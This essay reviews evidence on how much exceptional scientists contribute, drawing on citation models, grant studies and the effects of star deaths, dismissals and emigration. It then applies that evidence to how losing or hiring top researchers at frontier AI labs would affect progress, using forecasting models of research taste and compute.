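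AI researchers appear in these data only indirectly. The computer scientists averaged 1.45 articles each and the roboticists 1.92, and the Pareto curve fitted both groups better. But the data end in 2009 and cover only journals, while computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Counting papers would be even less useful at today's secretive frontier labs, where a report on a new model can have hundreds of authors and there is little indication of who contributed what.

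### A stable factor times luck

Even a perfect count of papers wouldn't measure how much each one matters, so researchers usually use citations for that. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used citations to separate luck from whatever is particular to a scientist, drawing on the careers of 2,887 physicists and data on scientists in other fields.

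They first found that the position of a scientist's most-cited paper was random, after accounting for how many papers people wrote at each career stage. If a physicist writes 50 papers, the most-cited one is as likely to be the first as the 25th or the last. If 30 of the 50 come in the first fifteen years, there is a 60% chance that the most-cited one does too. So scientists may do their most famous work early because they write more papers then, rather than because the quality of each paper declines later.

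This doesn't mean that all scientists are equally likely to write a highly cited paper. Some do so consistently, which would be very unlikely if everyone's papers drew their citations from the same pool. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed a model with two factors:

citations after ten years = Q × P

P is luck, which varies from paper to paper but follows the same lognormal distribution for every scientist. Q is specific to each scientist and stays constant throughout their career, so someone with twice the Q gets twice the citations with the same luck.

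Luck can hide a difference in Q. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one scientist has twice the Q of another, and that one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides a paper's citations by three. If we compare one paper by each, the higher-Q scientist's paper has more citations only about 67% of the time. If we compare the typical citations of 25 papers by each, the higher-Q scientist is ahead about 99% of the time. A single famous paper is therefore weak evidence of a high Q, and a long record is much better.

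But Q may not measure ability. *Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure and predict scientists' influence, gives a formula for Q that averages the logarithms of the citations to each of a scientist's papers, subtracts the average logarithm of luck, and then undoes the logarithm. Citations are the only information about the scientist in this formula, so anything that raises the citations of all their papers will raise Q, including a popular topic, a famous employer or well-connected co-authors.

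*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* reports that Q predicts outcomes outside its formula, both prizes and later citations. This is decent evidence that Q captures something lasting about a researcher, but it doesn't show that this is ability, because prize committees also notice reputation.

In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Mikhail Simkin concluded that if a high Q reflects any ability, it is more likely an ability to market one's work than to do better work. He has also argued that chance explains much of how papers gain citations. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes a model in which a scientist picks a few papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. The idea came from studying misprints in references. People who copy a reference also copy its misprints, and researchers used the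 spread of these errors to estimate that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists.

Copying citations helps already-cited papers gain more, but it doesn't by itself explain why the same person's papers keep doing well. To explain that, Simkin needs something that stays with the person, such as fame or skill at promotion. Both explanations are possible, and citations alone can't show which is right.

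Q may also be less constant than the model assumes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that people's most successful works tend to come close together. A streak can begin at any point in a career, and people don't produce more works during it. The best paper can therefore still come at a random time, with the second-best tending to be nearby. An employer who hires someone for a remarkable few years may be hiring them after their streak has ended.

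### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that recognition in science leads to more recognition. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* explains that scientists can't read everything, so they choose what to read partly by the author's reputation. As a result, papers of equal merit get unequal recognition, and the better-known author then finds it easier to get money, students and time for the next paper.

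This process can produce extreme inequality among people of equal ability. Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* that if success makes further success more likely, Lotka's inverse-square rule follows as a special case. For example, suppose that everyone in a field is equally able and publishes one paper, and that the chance of publishing another is 1/2 after the first paper, 2/3 after the second, 3/4 after the third, and so on. Half of them stop at one paper, but one in ten reaches ten papers and one in a hundred reaches a hundred. Someone who saw only the counts could easily conclude that a few researchers were far more able than the rest.

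Comparing people who barely won something with people who barely missed it can show whether this happens in real careers. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt did this in 2018 with recent PhDs who had applied for research grants in the Netherlands. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had almost the same review scores, so there was little reason to think one group was more able. Yet over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the gap partly to losers no longer competing for grants and partly to winners having more resources to put into further applications.

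There is good evidence for a Matthew effect in funding, but weaker evidence that it also affects what people discover. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, found that winners later raised more research income but, in the sample as a whole, did no better on other academic measures. Women who won did gain more citations than women who didn't. In Russia, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that medical researchers who won grants didn't increase their publications or citations more than rejected applicants did. Combining the data with similar studies from four other countries showed a small benefit, which the paper attributed to the winners having published more to begin with.

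Failure may even help some people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared young scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those who missed were more likely to leave the system, but those who stayed later did better than the winners. This didn't seem to be only because the less determined had dropped out.

These comparisons weaken the idea that one early success explains a star's later output. They can't rule out a larger effect from advantages that build up over a career, such as a good supervisor, then a job at a famous university, then a large laboratory. They also describe people near a cut-off, who may not resemble those at the very top.

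According to *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods*, the top 1% of researchers receive about 10% of the funding from the NIH's main research grants. If they also wrote 10% of the papers, they would have ten times the average output but only average output per dollar, so their output would not be evidence of exceptional quality. The same problem arises at an AI lab when one researcher gets far more compute than another.

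### Thresholds

*Productivity as a function of ability in theoretical fields*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a threshold view of ability. On this kind of view, people below a certain ability contribute almost nothing to theoretical work, unlike in most manual work. A bricklayer who works at half the usual speed still builds half a wall in a day, but someone who can't understand a branch of mathematics won't prove theorems in it, however long they spend.

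If this is right, a small increase in difficulty can greatly reduce the number of people who can help. On a bell curve, about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average, but only about one in 740 is more than three. Raising the ability a problem requires from two standard deviations to three therefore leaves about a seventeenth as many people who could solve it. This would support Yudkowsky's belief that very few people could work out how to build a safe AGI, if the problem has such a threshold and the threshold is high.

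But ability has no natural unit. One person might think that Einstein was only slightly more intelligent than most people, and that slight differences in intelligence lead to huge differences in achievement in physics. Another might think that he was vastly more intelligent and that achievement is proportional to intelligence. They would make the same predictions about physicists' achievements, because they disagree only about the scale used to measure intelligence.

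A strict threshold avoids part of this problem, since changing the scale can't turn zero output into some output. In principle, one could check whether people below a certain rank contribute nothing to a field even with plenty of time and help. Lotka's and Shockley's counts don't show this, because someone with no papers may have lacked the ability, or may have been teaching, building equipment for others or working on a problem that turned out to be a dead end.

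Luck can also look like a threshold of ability. If a dozen equally able scientists each try a different approach to a problem and only one approach works, the scientist who chose it will appear in hindsight to be the only one who was good enough. But a funder who had paid for just one scientist of that ability would probably have got nothing.

Where thresholds do exist, they can move. Better software, for example, lets people run experiments that they couldn't have programmed themselves.

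### From output back to ability

If a researcher's skills multiply together to determine output, a gap in output exaggerates the gap in ability. But paper counts can also understate the gap in ability, because they count a breakthrough the same as a minor result. So we can't treat the ratio of two researchers' output as the ratio of their ability.

Success with different employers, topics and collaborators is much better evidence of a researcher's ability than success at a single laboratory. It is still imperfect evidence, because researchers keep their reputations when they move, and a good reputation can itself help them succeed.

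Shared credit makes it harder to infer ability from output. If a professor puts her name on 30 papers a year from a laboratory of 15 people, she appears to produce fifteen times as much as a scientist who works alone and writes two, even though the laboratory also produces two papers per person. The professor may still be exceptional if her students do good work because of the problems she chooses, but to know that, one would have to see what they produce without her.

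Hiring exceptional researchers is worth a lot to an employer if their output would be just as high in a new job, whether it comes from a rare gift or from several ordinary skills whose effects multiply. But if most of their output came from grants, reputation and a large team, the employer might do better to give the same resources to people it already has.

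## What happened to science when leading researchers were lost

Some of the best evidence on whether exceptional researchers are hard to replace comes from cases in which leading scientists died suddenly or were dismissed by governments. Economists have compared what happened to the people around them with what happened to similar scientists who lost nobody. These cases are useful because it is hard to tell what a laboratory would produce without its professor while she is still running it. Sociologists had answered the question decades earlier, using cases in which several people made the same discovery.

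### Simultaneous discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. In their 1922 article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They largely thought that inventions are inevitable, because once a culture has all the parts of an invention, somebody will put them together.

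Robert Merton proposed in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with a single known discoverer. A multiple is a discovery that more than one person makes independently. Scientists often drop a line of work when somebody else publishes first, so the record omits many people who would have made a discovery. Merton (1963) added that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly noticed simultaneous discoveries over the previous century and a half.

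*Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist. Many of his discoveries were still unknown when he died, and others rediscovered them. One was Ohm's law, that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage. Cavendish had found it by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827, so physicists still learned the law without Cavendish's work, but 46 years later.

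Merton thought exceptional scientists were important because replacing one would take many less able people, each supplying part of the work. He counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other scientists also made, but it took 30 of those scientists to make them all.

A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show that most discoveries are simultaneous, because nobody compiled an equally careful list of discoveries that only one person made. Chance alone would also produce many simultaneous discoveries. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples are grasped by nobody, 368 by one man, and 264 by two or more. Each man has a 63% chance of sharing his apple. If discoveries worked like this, losing a scientist would delay a little over a third of the discoveries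 they would have made.

Two discoveries listed as the same may also differ in important ways. Leibniz's notation for calculus was easier to use than Newton's. British mathematicians fell behind the rest of Europe in the following century, which historians often blame on their loyalty to Newton. Even if calculus was inevitable by then, it mattered whose version people learned.

### The Ortega hypothesis

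If other people could have made most discoveries, those people might be a few other exceptional scientists or many ordinary ones. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (quoted in The Spectator, 1972). He thought modern science had methods that people could apply successfully without being brilliant. Sociologists call his claim about mediocre scientists the Ortega hypothesis.

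In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole used physicists' citations to test the idea that science advances through the work of many ordinary scientists. They found that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work on which later discoveries built, and that even papers of minor significance relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. The Coles tentatively suggested that science might progress as quickly with fewer scientists.

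Later studies mostly agreed with them about citations. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) found that in every field of science, highly cited papers cite other highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers do. The paper presents this as support for the "Newton hypothesis", named after Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

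But citations are a poor record of who contributed. They leave out the technician who got an instrument to work and the colleague whose failed experiment saved others a year of work. Scientists also copy many of their citations from other papers. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found signs of this even in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis, where researchers used citations to measure influence.

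Even if citations perfectly recorded whose work physicists used, they wouldn't show that the Coles' eminent physicists were irreplaceable. Suppose ten physicists are looking for the same effect and any of them would find it within a year. The first to publish gets the citations, and the other nine appear to have contributed nothing. But if a funder dismissed those nine and the tenth then fell ill, no one would be left to find the effect. The Coles showed that physicists build on the work of a few people, but not how long it would have taken others to do that work.

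### Calculating the delay

In a simple model, the delay from losing a leading researcher depends on how often she and her rivals find important results. Suppose she averages one a year and all her rivals together average 0.5. If everyone's chance of success stays the same from week to week, the average wait for the next result is one divided by the combined rate. That is 1/1.5 years, or 8 months, with her and 1/0.5 years, or 24 months, without her, so losing her delays the next result by 16 months on average.

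Now suppose her rivals have a combined rate of 5 a year. The average wait is 61 days with her and 73 days without her, so losing her delays the result by only 12 days. She is just as good a researcher as before. In general, if her rate is L and her rivals' combined rate is r:

average delay = 1/r − 1/(L + r)

The delay can't exceed 1/r, however large L becomes. If the rivals' rate is 5 per year, a researcher ten times as productive would save the field 49 days per result, and an infinitely productive one would save 73. Delays can therefore be small even when ability is very unequal, provided that enough other people are working on the same thing.

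Delays add up when each result must wait for the previous one. If progress requires ten such results, losing the leader delays it by about four months when rivals have a rate of 5, and by over 13 years when they have a rate of 0.5.

The model assumes that her rivals work at the same rate whether or not she is there. But they may depend on her ideas, and if their rate fell from 5 to 4.5 when she left, the delay would grow from 12 days to 20. Her departure might instead attract newcomers, and if they raised the rate from 5 to 6, there would be no delay. To find out which is more realistic, we need to know how other scientists respond when a leading researcher is lost.

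### What collaborators lose

Able scientists choose able collaborators, so the high output of people who work with stars is weak evidence that the stars make them more productive. Sudden deaths are more informative because they don't depend on how well a collaboration is going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the field, and identified 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. On average, these stars were 57 years old and had published 139 papers. They followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author, and compared the co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had survived.

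After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by 8%, or by 5% excluding papers written with the star. These figures give more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. The fall became clear only after three or four years, and there was no sign of recovery, so grief is an unlikely explanation. When the economists assigned made-up dates of death to stars who had survived, their co-authors' output did not fall.

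The star might have supplied a particular skill, useful connections or ideas. If it was mainly a skill, the closest and most recent collaborators should have suffered most, but the differences were small and could have been chance. If it was connections, losing a star who sat on the panels that award government grants should have been worse, and it wasn't. Co-authors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost more, about 12%. Losing a heavily cited star was also worse than losing a less cited one, while the size of a star's grants made no such difference. This suggests that the co-authors missed the star's ideas, although the economists couldn't rule out other advantages, such as influence over journal editors.

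Each star had an average of 47 co-authors in the data. If each co-author's output fell by 5 to 8%, the combined loss was equivalent to losing two to four co-authors entirely, in addition to the star's own work. But the data cover only co-authors who were on the staff of medical schools or later joined it, and they leave out the star's competitors.

### Who moves in afterwards

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Two of the same economists, Azoulay and Graff Zivin, later tested this idea with Fons-Rosen in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied a larger group of 452 elite life scientists who had died while still active, about half of them after a long illness. They compared these stars' subfields with similar ones whose stars had lived, using software to identify papers on similar topics from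 their titles, abstracts and keywords. The comparison covered everyone who published in a subfield, including people who had never worked with the star.

Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these subfields, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline reduced the total by roughly 2%, while the increase from other scientists raised it by nearly 8%. Overall, the subfields published about 5% more papers, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The economists excluded the star's own papers from the count, so the star's death didn't reduce it directly.

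Most of the new papers came from outsiders, who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on its central topics but relied on more recent research from outside it and rarely cited the star. They also wrote more of the highly cited papers, and the increase was largest among the most cited.

Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel and another three had edited a journal, so few could have used those positions to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues thought that outsiders didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. The subfields of the most accomplished stars attracted the most newcomers after the star died, which fits this explanation. Fewer came when the star's collaborators had influence over funding or formed a close-knit group, although many of these differences could be due to chance.

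The newcomers' total output didn't rise after a star died. They published more in the star's subfield and less in others. The subfields that grew most had also been losing momentum in the star's last years, so they may be weak evidence of what happens when a field loses a star at their peak. And a scientist who holds a field back late in their career may have created much of it earlier. These findings therefore don't show that science is better off when its leaders die.

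The two studies of deaths are compatible. The first found that co-authors never fully made up for losing a star scientist, while the second found that other people kept the subfield going, partly in a different direction. A lab that loses its leader to an accident may therefore be in serious trouble even if the field barely slows down.

### Dismissed professors and bombed buildings

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Times Higher Education reports that about 18% of mathematics professors in Germany lost their posts within two years. Göttingen, then perhaps the best place in the world for mathematics and physics, lost Emmy Noether, Richard Courant and Max Born, while some other departments lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study how the losses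 affected students, colleagues and whole departments.

Losing professors hurt their students' careers. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, compared PhD students in mathematics before and after their departments lost professors to dismissals. He estimated that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made its students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become full professors, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all during their lifetimes. The dismissals did the most harm to students of highly cited professors.

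Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that the professors who stayed became less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even very good ones. Most professors in a department weren't working together, so this is compatible with the fall in output among the dead stars' co-authors. An earlier version of the study found that the quality of a professor's co-authors, wherever they worked, strongly affected the professor's productivity. Location also made no clear difference to the fall in output among the dead stars' co-authors.

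Students depend on the people in their department much more than established professors do. A professor can get help by letter, but students have few contacts elsewhere and need someone nearby to suggest a problem and tell them when they have gone wrong. Losing its best researchers could therefore still harm a department, despite the null result for colleagues, because much of those researchers' value may have come from training students.

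*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how the dismissals and Allied bombing in the Second World War affected university departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect didn't last.

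A department can decline even if everyone who stays is as productive as before, because it no longer has the work of those who left and may find it harder to replace them. Waldinger found that losing stars did much more damage than losing others because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. Once Göttingen's best mathematicians were gone, others who had left would have had less reason to return, and young mathematicians would have had less reason to apply. Science as a whole lost less than Göttingen did. Courant went to New York and built up the mathematics institute now named after him, and Born continued his work in Britain.

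### What happened where they went

Some of the best evidence on what leading researchers add to a field comes from the places that gained them. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studies chemists who fled to the United States. It compares American patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, across 166 US patent office categories. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, this comparison accounts for the possibility that American invention was rising anyway in fields where German chemists were active.

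*German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (NBER, 2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' fields after 1933 and remained high into the 1950s. The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists repeated the analysis using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to adapt to American demand. They again found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from researchers who were new to the field, and inventors already working there didn't become more productive.

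So newcomers entered American chemistry when stars arrived, but in biology they came after stars died. One possible reason is that a star attracts people to a field while it is new and puts them off once it is established. The émigré chemists brought knowledge few Americans had, which opened up new problems. The biologists who died had led established subfields for years, and other people may have felt there was little left for them to do.

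The Soviet Union's collapse allowed a similar comparison in mathematics, which George Borjas and Kirk Doran reported in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). For decades, Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart and specialised in different areas. Hundreds of Soviet mathematicians, many of them excellent, then moved to the United States. Americans in the Soviet specialities went on to publish far less than their earlier careers would have predicted, and became less likely to write a paper that had a major impact, even though they had seemed best placed to benefit from the newcomers' ideas. The Soviet mathematicians' own work filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

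Jobs probably explain much of the difference from chemistry. American universities had a limited number of posts in mathematics, and a Soviet mathematician who took one kept someone else out. The leading journals also had limited space. But a company that saw a profitable new area of chemistry could hire more chemists. Adding excellent people to a field seems to increase its output much more when the field can also expand.

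### From universities to AI labs

One important difference between frontier AI research and all of these cases is the cost of experiments. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results about newcomers may not apply to fields like particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work. They looked separately at biomedical subfields with many clinical trials, which also need a lot of infrastructure, and found effects of a similar size, but the sample was too small to be confident in them. A biologist who wants to enter a subfield after its star dies can apply for a grant, but an outsider who wants to try a new way of training the largest models needs a lab to provide the compute.

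The comparison between professors and buildings is also out of date for AI. Mathematicians in the 1930s needed little more than a library, and a department could rebuild a bombed laboratory in a few years. Equipment appears to matter more in recent evidence. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment and materials built up over time produced substantially less for years, while those who lost only generic equipment soon recovered. AI chips are closer to generic equipment, since a lab can rent more if any are available, but a lab's code and data are specialised. If a lab lost a tenth of its compute, the drop in its output could well be more than a quarter of the drop from losing a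 tenth of its researchers.

Waldinger's result about colleagues may understate how much researchers at an AI lab depend on one another. Professors in the 1930s mostly chose their own problems, whereas hundreds of people at a lab can work on a single model. If a leader is unusually good at deciding what to train, losing them affects everyone's work. But several others at the lab may know most of what the leader knew, which was less likely in a biology subfield spread across many universities.

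Leading AI researchers rarely die in mid-career. Labs usually lose them when they join another lab or start one, which is more like emigration than death. When Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, OpenAI lost some of its best researchers, but the field gained a strong competitor. Competitors raise the rate r in the delay calculation and make each remaining leader easier to replace. If a lab has no spare compute, hiring a leading researcher is more like the Soviet case, because every experiment the new hire runs displaces someone else's.

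Star researchers may hold back rival ideas in AI too. People often blame *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, for discouraging research on neural networks. This is hard to verify, since neural networks also needed more data and faster computers than anyone had at the time. At a frontier lab, a mistaken leader can do more than discourage people, because leaders often decide which experiments get compute. If that leader left, an approach they had rejected could get much more compute.

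The evidence suggests that losing one leading researcher would only briefly delay results that many well-funded groups are pursuing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and much of its method. DeepSeek's work wasn't fully independent, because o1 had already shown that the approach could work. Without OpenAI, DeepSeek might have taken much longer or tried something else. Still, with so many capable people training language models, the method seems unlikely to have gone undiscovered for many years.

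The delay could be much longer for a problem that only two or three people in the world are working on, even if none of them is famous. It could also be longer if the field lost many leaders at once. The studies of deaths measure what happens when a field loses one star and everyone who might take over remains. The German dismissals removed far more people, and the departments that lost them still hadn't recovered decades later.

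## How much the best researchers speed up AI progress

Universities lose scientists often enough for economists to measure the effects, but only a handful of labs train the most capable AI models, and nobody has made a similar measurement for them. Estimates of what their best researchers contribute come instead from forecasting models, small surveys, salaries and a few cases in which a lab hired or lost many people at once. Some of these estimates seem to conflict, often because they answer different questions. For example, losing its thirty best people could slow a lab a lot even if losing thirty people picked at random would barely slow it.

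### Taste times throughput

The AI Futures Project published an unusually explicit model in December 2025. Its forecasters mainly wanted to know what will happen as AI systems take over research, but they first had to represent the people who do it now. Their central formula is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the rate at which a lab codes and runs experiments. Taste determines how much the lab learns from each experiment. Since the two multiply, doubling a lab's taste helps as much as doubling its throughput.

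Throughput depends on coding labour and compute, and both have diminishing returns. Programmers who work in parallel get in each other's way, so ten of them count as only about three. Ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The forecasters then combine the two:

throughput = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C and L are compute and labour after those diminishing returns, α is the weight on compute, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The forecasters' median estimate of ρ is −0.155. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), or about 0.87, so a shortage of either input limits what a lab gains from more of the other. With equal weights, assumed here for simplicity, doubling the number of coders raises throughput by 19% and doubling compute raises it by 25%. Multiplying the number of coders by ten raises it by only 73%.

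Taste follows a lognormal curve. The forecasters give the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5, so a researcher at the 90th percentile has 1.7 times the median taste and one at the 99th has 2.7 times. Taste is much less concentrated among the top researchers than paper counts are. The top 5% of researchers have about 11% of the total taste, whereas under Lotka's rule the top 5% of authors write about 44% of the papers.

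In this model, a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' tastes. That average is about 1.09, slightly above the median because the upper tail raises it. If every researcher were as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile, the lab's taste would be about 3.4 times as high (3.7 divided by 1.09). If the lab lost its best tenth, average taste would fall by about 11%. The lab would also have fewer people to write code, which would lower throughput by about 3% with the equal weights above. Losing a random tenth would lower throughput by the same amount but leave average taste about the same.

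These effects apply to software, meaning how efficiently a lab turns compute into capable models. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) attributes about half of current progress to growth in the compute used for training. If compute kept growing at the same rate, a 3.4-fold speed-up in software would make overall AI progress about 2.2 times as fast. An 11% fall in taste would slow overall progress by about 5%, so a year's progress would take roughly three weeks longer. The speed-up would fade somewhat over time, because the forecasters assume that each software improvement is harder to find than the last.

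The figure of 3.7 rests on a small survey and the forecasters' own judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, warns that only some of its numbers come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The forecasters used twelve survey answers to check whether each extra standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same amount. It seemed to, since the steps near the top were about as large as the average step between the median and the top, but they still advised great caution.

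The model's use of an average is a more serious problem. A critic pointed out that a few people set a lab's research directions, so they should count for more than their share of the headcount. The forecasters replied that they had meant to replace the average but didn't get to it in time. A more accurate version would have to track how much compute each researcher controls.

Suppose the best tenth of a lab's researchers decide how to use half of its experiment compute, and everyone else decides how to use the other half. The lab's taste, weighted by compute, is then 1.56 instead of 1.09. If the best tenth left and the remaining staff shared their compute equally, taste would fall by 37%. If the best of the remaining staff took charge of that half instead, taste would fall by 20%. So even if 3.7 is exactly right, losing the best tenth could reduce a lab's taste by anything from about a tenth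 to more than a third, depending on who decides how to use the compute and who replaces the researchers who leave.

### Guesses from inside the labs

Kokotajlo and Lifland had used a different method in April 2025. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everybody was as good as the company's best person and one where everybody was as good as its median person. The two forecasters expected the first company to do research about four times as fast. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, with experiment selection alone accounting for a factor of 3.25.

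A real lab has a mixture of people, so the forecasters assumed that it already gets half of this benefit. They estimated that raising everyone in a real lab to the level of the best would make research 2.5 times as fast, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 5. Going from all-median staff to the real mixture gives the other factor of 2.5, for a total of 6.25.

If a real lab is 2.5 times as fast as a lab of median researchers, as the April forecast assumes, then bringing everyone to the median would slow research by 60%. In the December model, the same change would lower average taste by less than 9%. The April figures also include skill at implementing experiments, but that explains only part of the gap. The two forecasts differ mostly in how much a few excellent people improve the work of a whole lab, and neither has much evidence on this.

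Eight friends of the forecasters are a poor sample, and nobody has worked at a company where everyone is as good as its best researcher. But unlike most people with opinions on the question, the eight friends had seen the work it was about.

The same forecast includes informal polls about how compute affects research speed. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the typical respondent thought ten times as much compute would make their research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate of 1.18 times. With only a tenth of their compute, they expected to work at 0.6 times their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at frontier labs, whose experiments are larger, would fall to 0.4 times their current speed.

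Taken at face value, the poll results would mean that excellent colleagues are worth more than ten times the compute. But most of the respondents probably didn't train frontier models. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on faster progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so much more thinking wouldn't speed things up enormously.

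### When compute is scarce

When a lab has more ideas than it can test, additional researchers are less useful, but research taste may matter more. If the lab has a hundred ideas and can test ten, somebody who can tell which ten to test could help a great deal, while another good programmer can't do much about the other ninety.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the value of labour by imagining a lab with the same total compute as a current one but fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects that lab to achieve much less must think that labour matters. In a related LessWrong discussion, one person imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This person guessed that the company might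 progress ten times more slowly.

Another participant replied that these employees wouldn't have time to write code for all the experiments they had the compute to run. Compute would no longer limit them, whereas researchers at real labs keep asking for more of it. This is a good objection because worse researchers could slow a lab down greatly even if better ones couldn't speed it up by nearly as much. The example also changes speed and ability together, so it can't show how much of the delay comes from ability.

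Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and looked at how the labs' use of compute and staff changed as the relative cost of the two changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest one can replace the other.

Whether compute can substitute for researchers depends on how one counts compute. Suppose a lab's compute grows a hundredfold while its staff stays the same. Each researcher then has a hundred times as many chips, and compute looks like a good substitute for people. But if a frontier model also takes a hundred times as much compute to train, each researcher can run no more experiments at that scale than before. This is why the baseline model found that compute and researchers are strong substitutes, while the alternative gave an elasticity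 near zero. Data from only four labs makes it hard to choose between the two models. The AI Futures value of 0.87 falls between their estimates, but its forecasters weren't confident either. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up progress ran from 2 to 201 times.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's versions measures taste separately from other labour. Good researchers can learn a lot with little compute if small experiments reliably predict what works in large ones. Otherwise, even those with superb taste have to wait for the large experiments.

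*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, gives some reason to worry about small experiments. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the researchers estimated from other studies that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold.

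They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM, a neural network that reads text one word at a time, grew with compute, while the gains from many other innovations grew little. When they extrapolated this trend to frontier scale, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

The transformer, a single idea from eight people, contributed more than the rest combined, which could support the view that exceptional researchers matter. But it drew on techniques that many people were using, so its importance doesn't show that its inventors were irreplaceable. Some of the credit also belongs to compute, because the same idea was worth far more on the large models of 2023 than on small ones. The researchers who benefited most were those who guessed early that its advantage would keep growing.

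Adding more researchers may speed up progress even less than current models predict. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the common assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. If each doubling helps less than the last, a large lab would gain more from better judgement than from more researchers.

### How many people would have to leave

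In 2026, Terence Coelho asked on LessWrong how many AI researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over the next year. In his hypothetical, someone who knew everybody's record would choose the best researchers to quit, and labs could hire replacements immediately.

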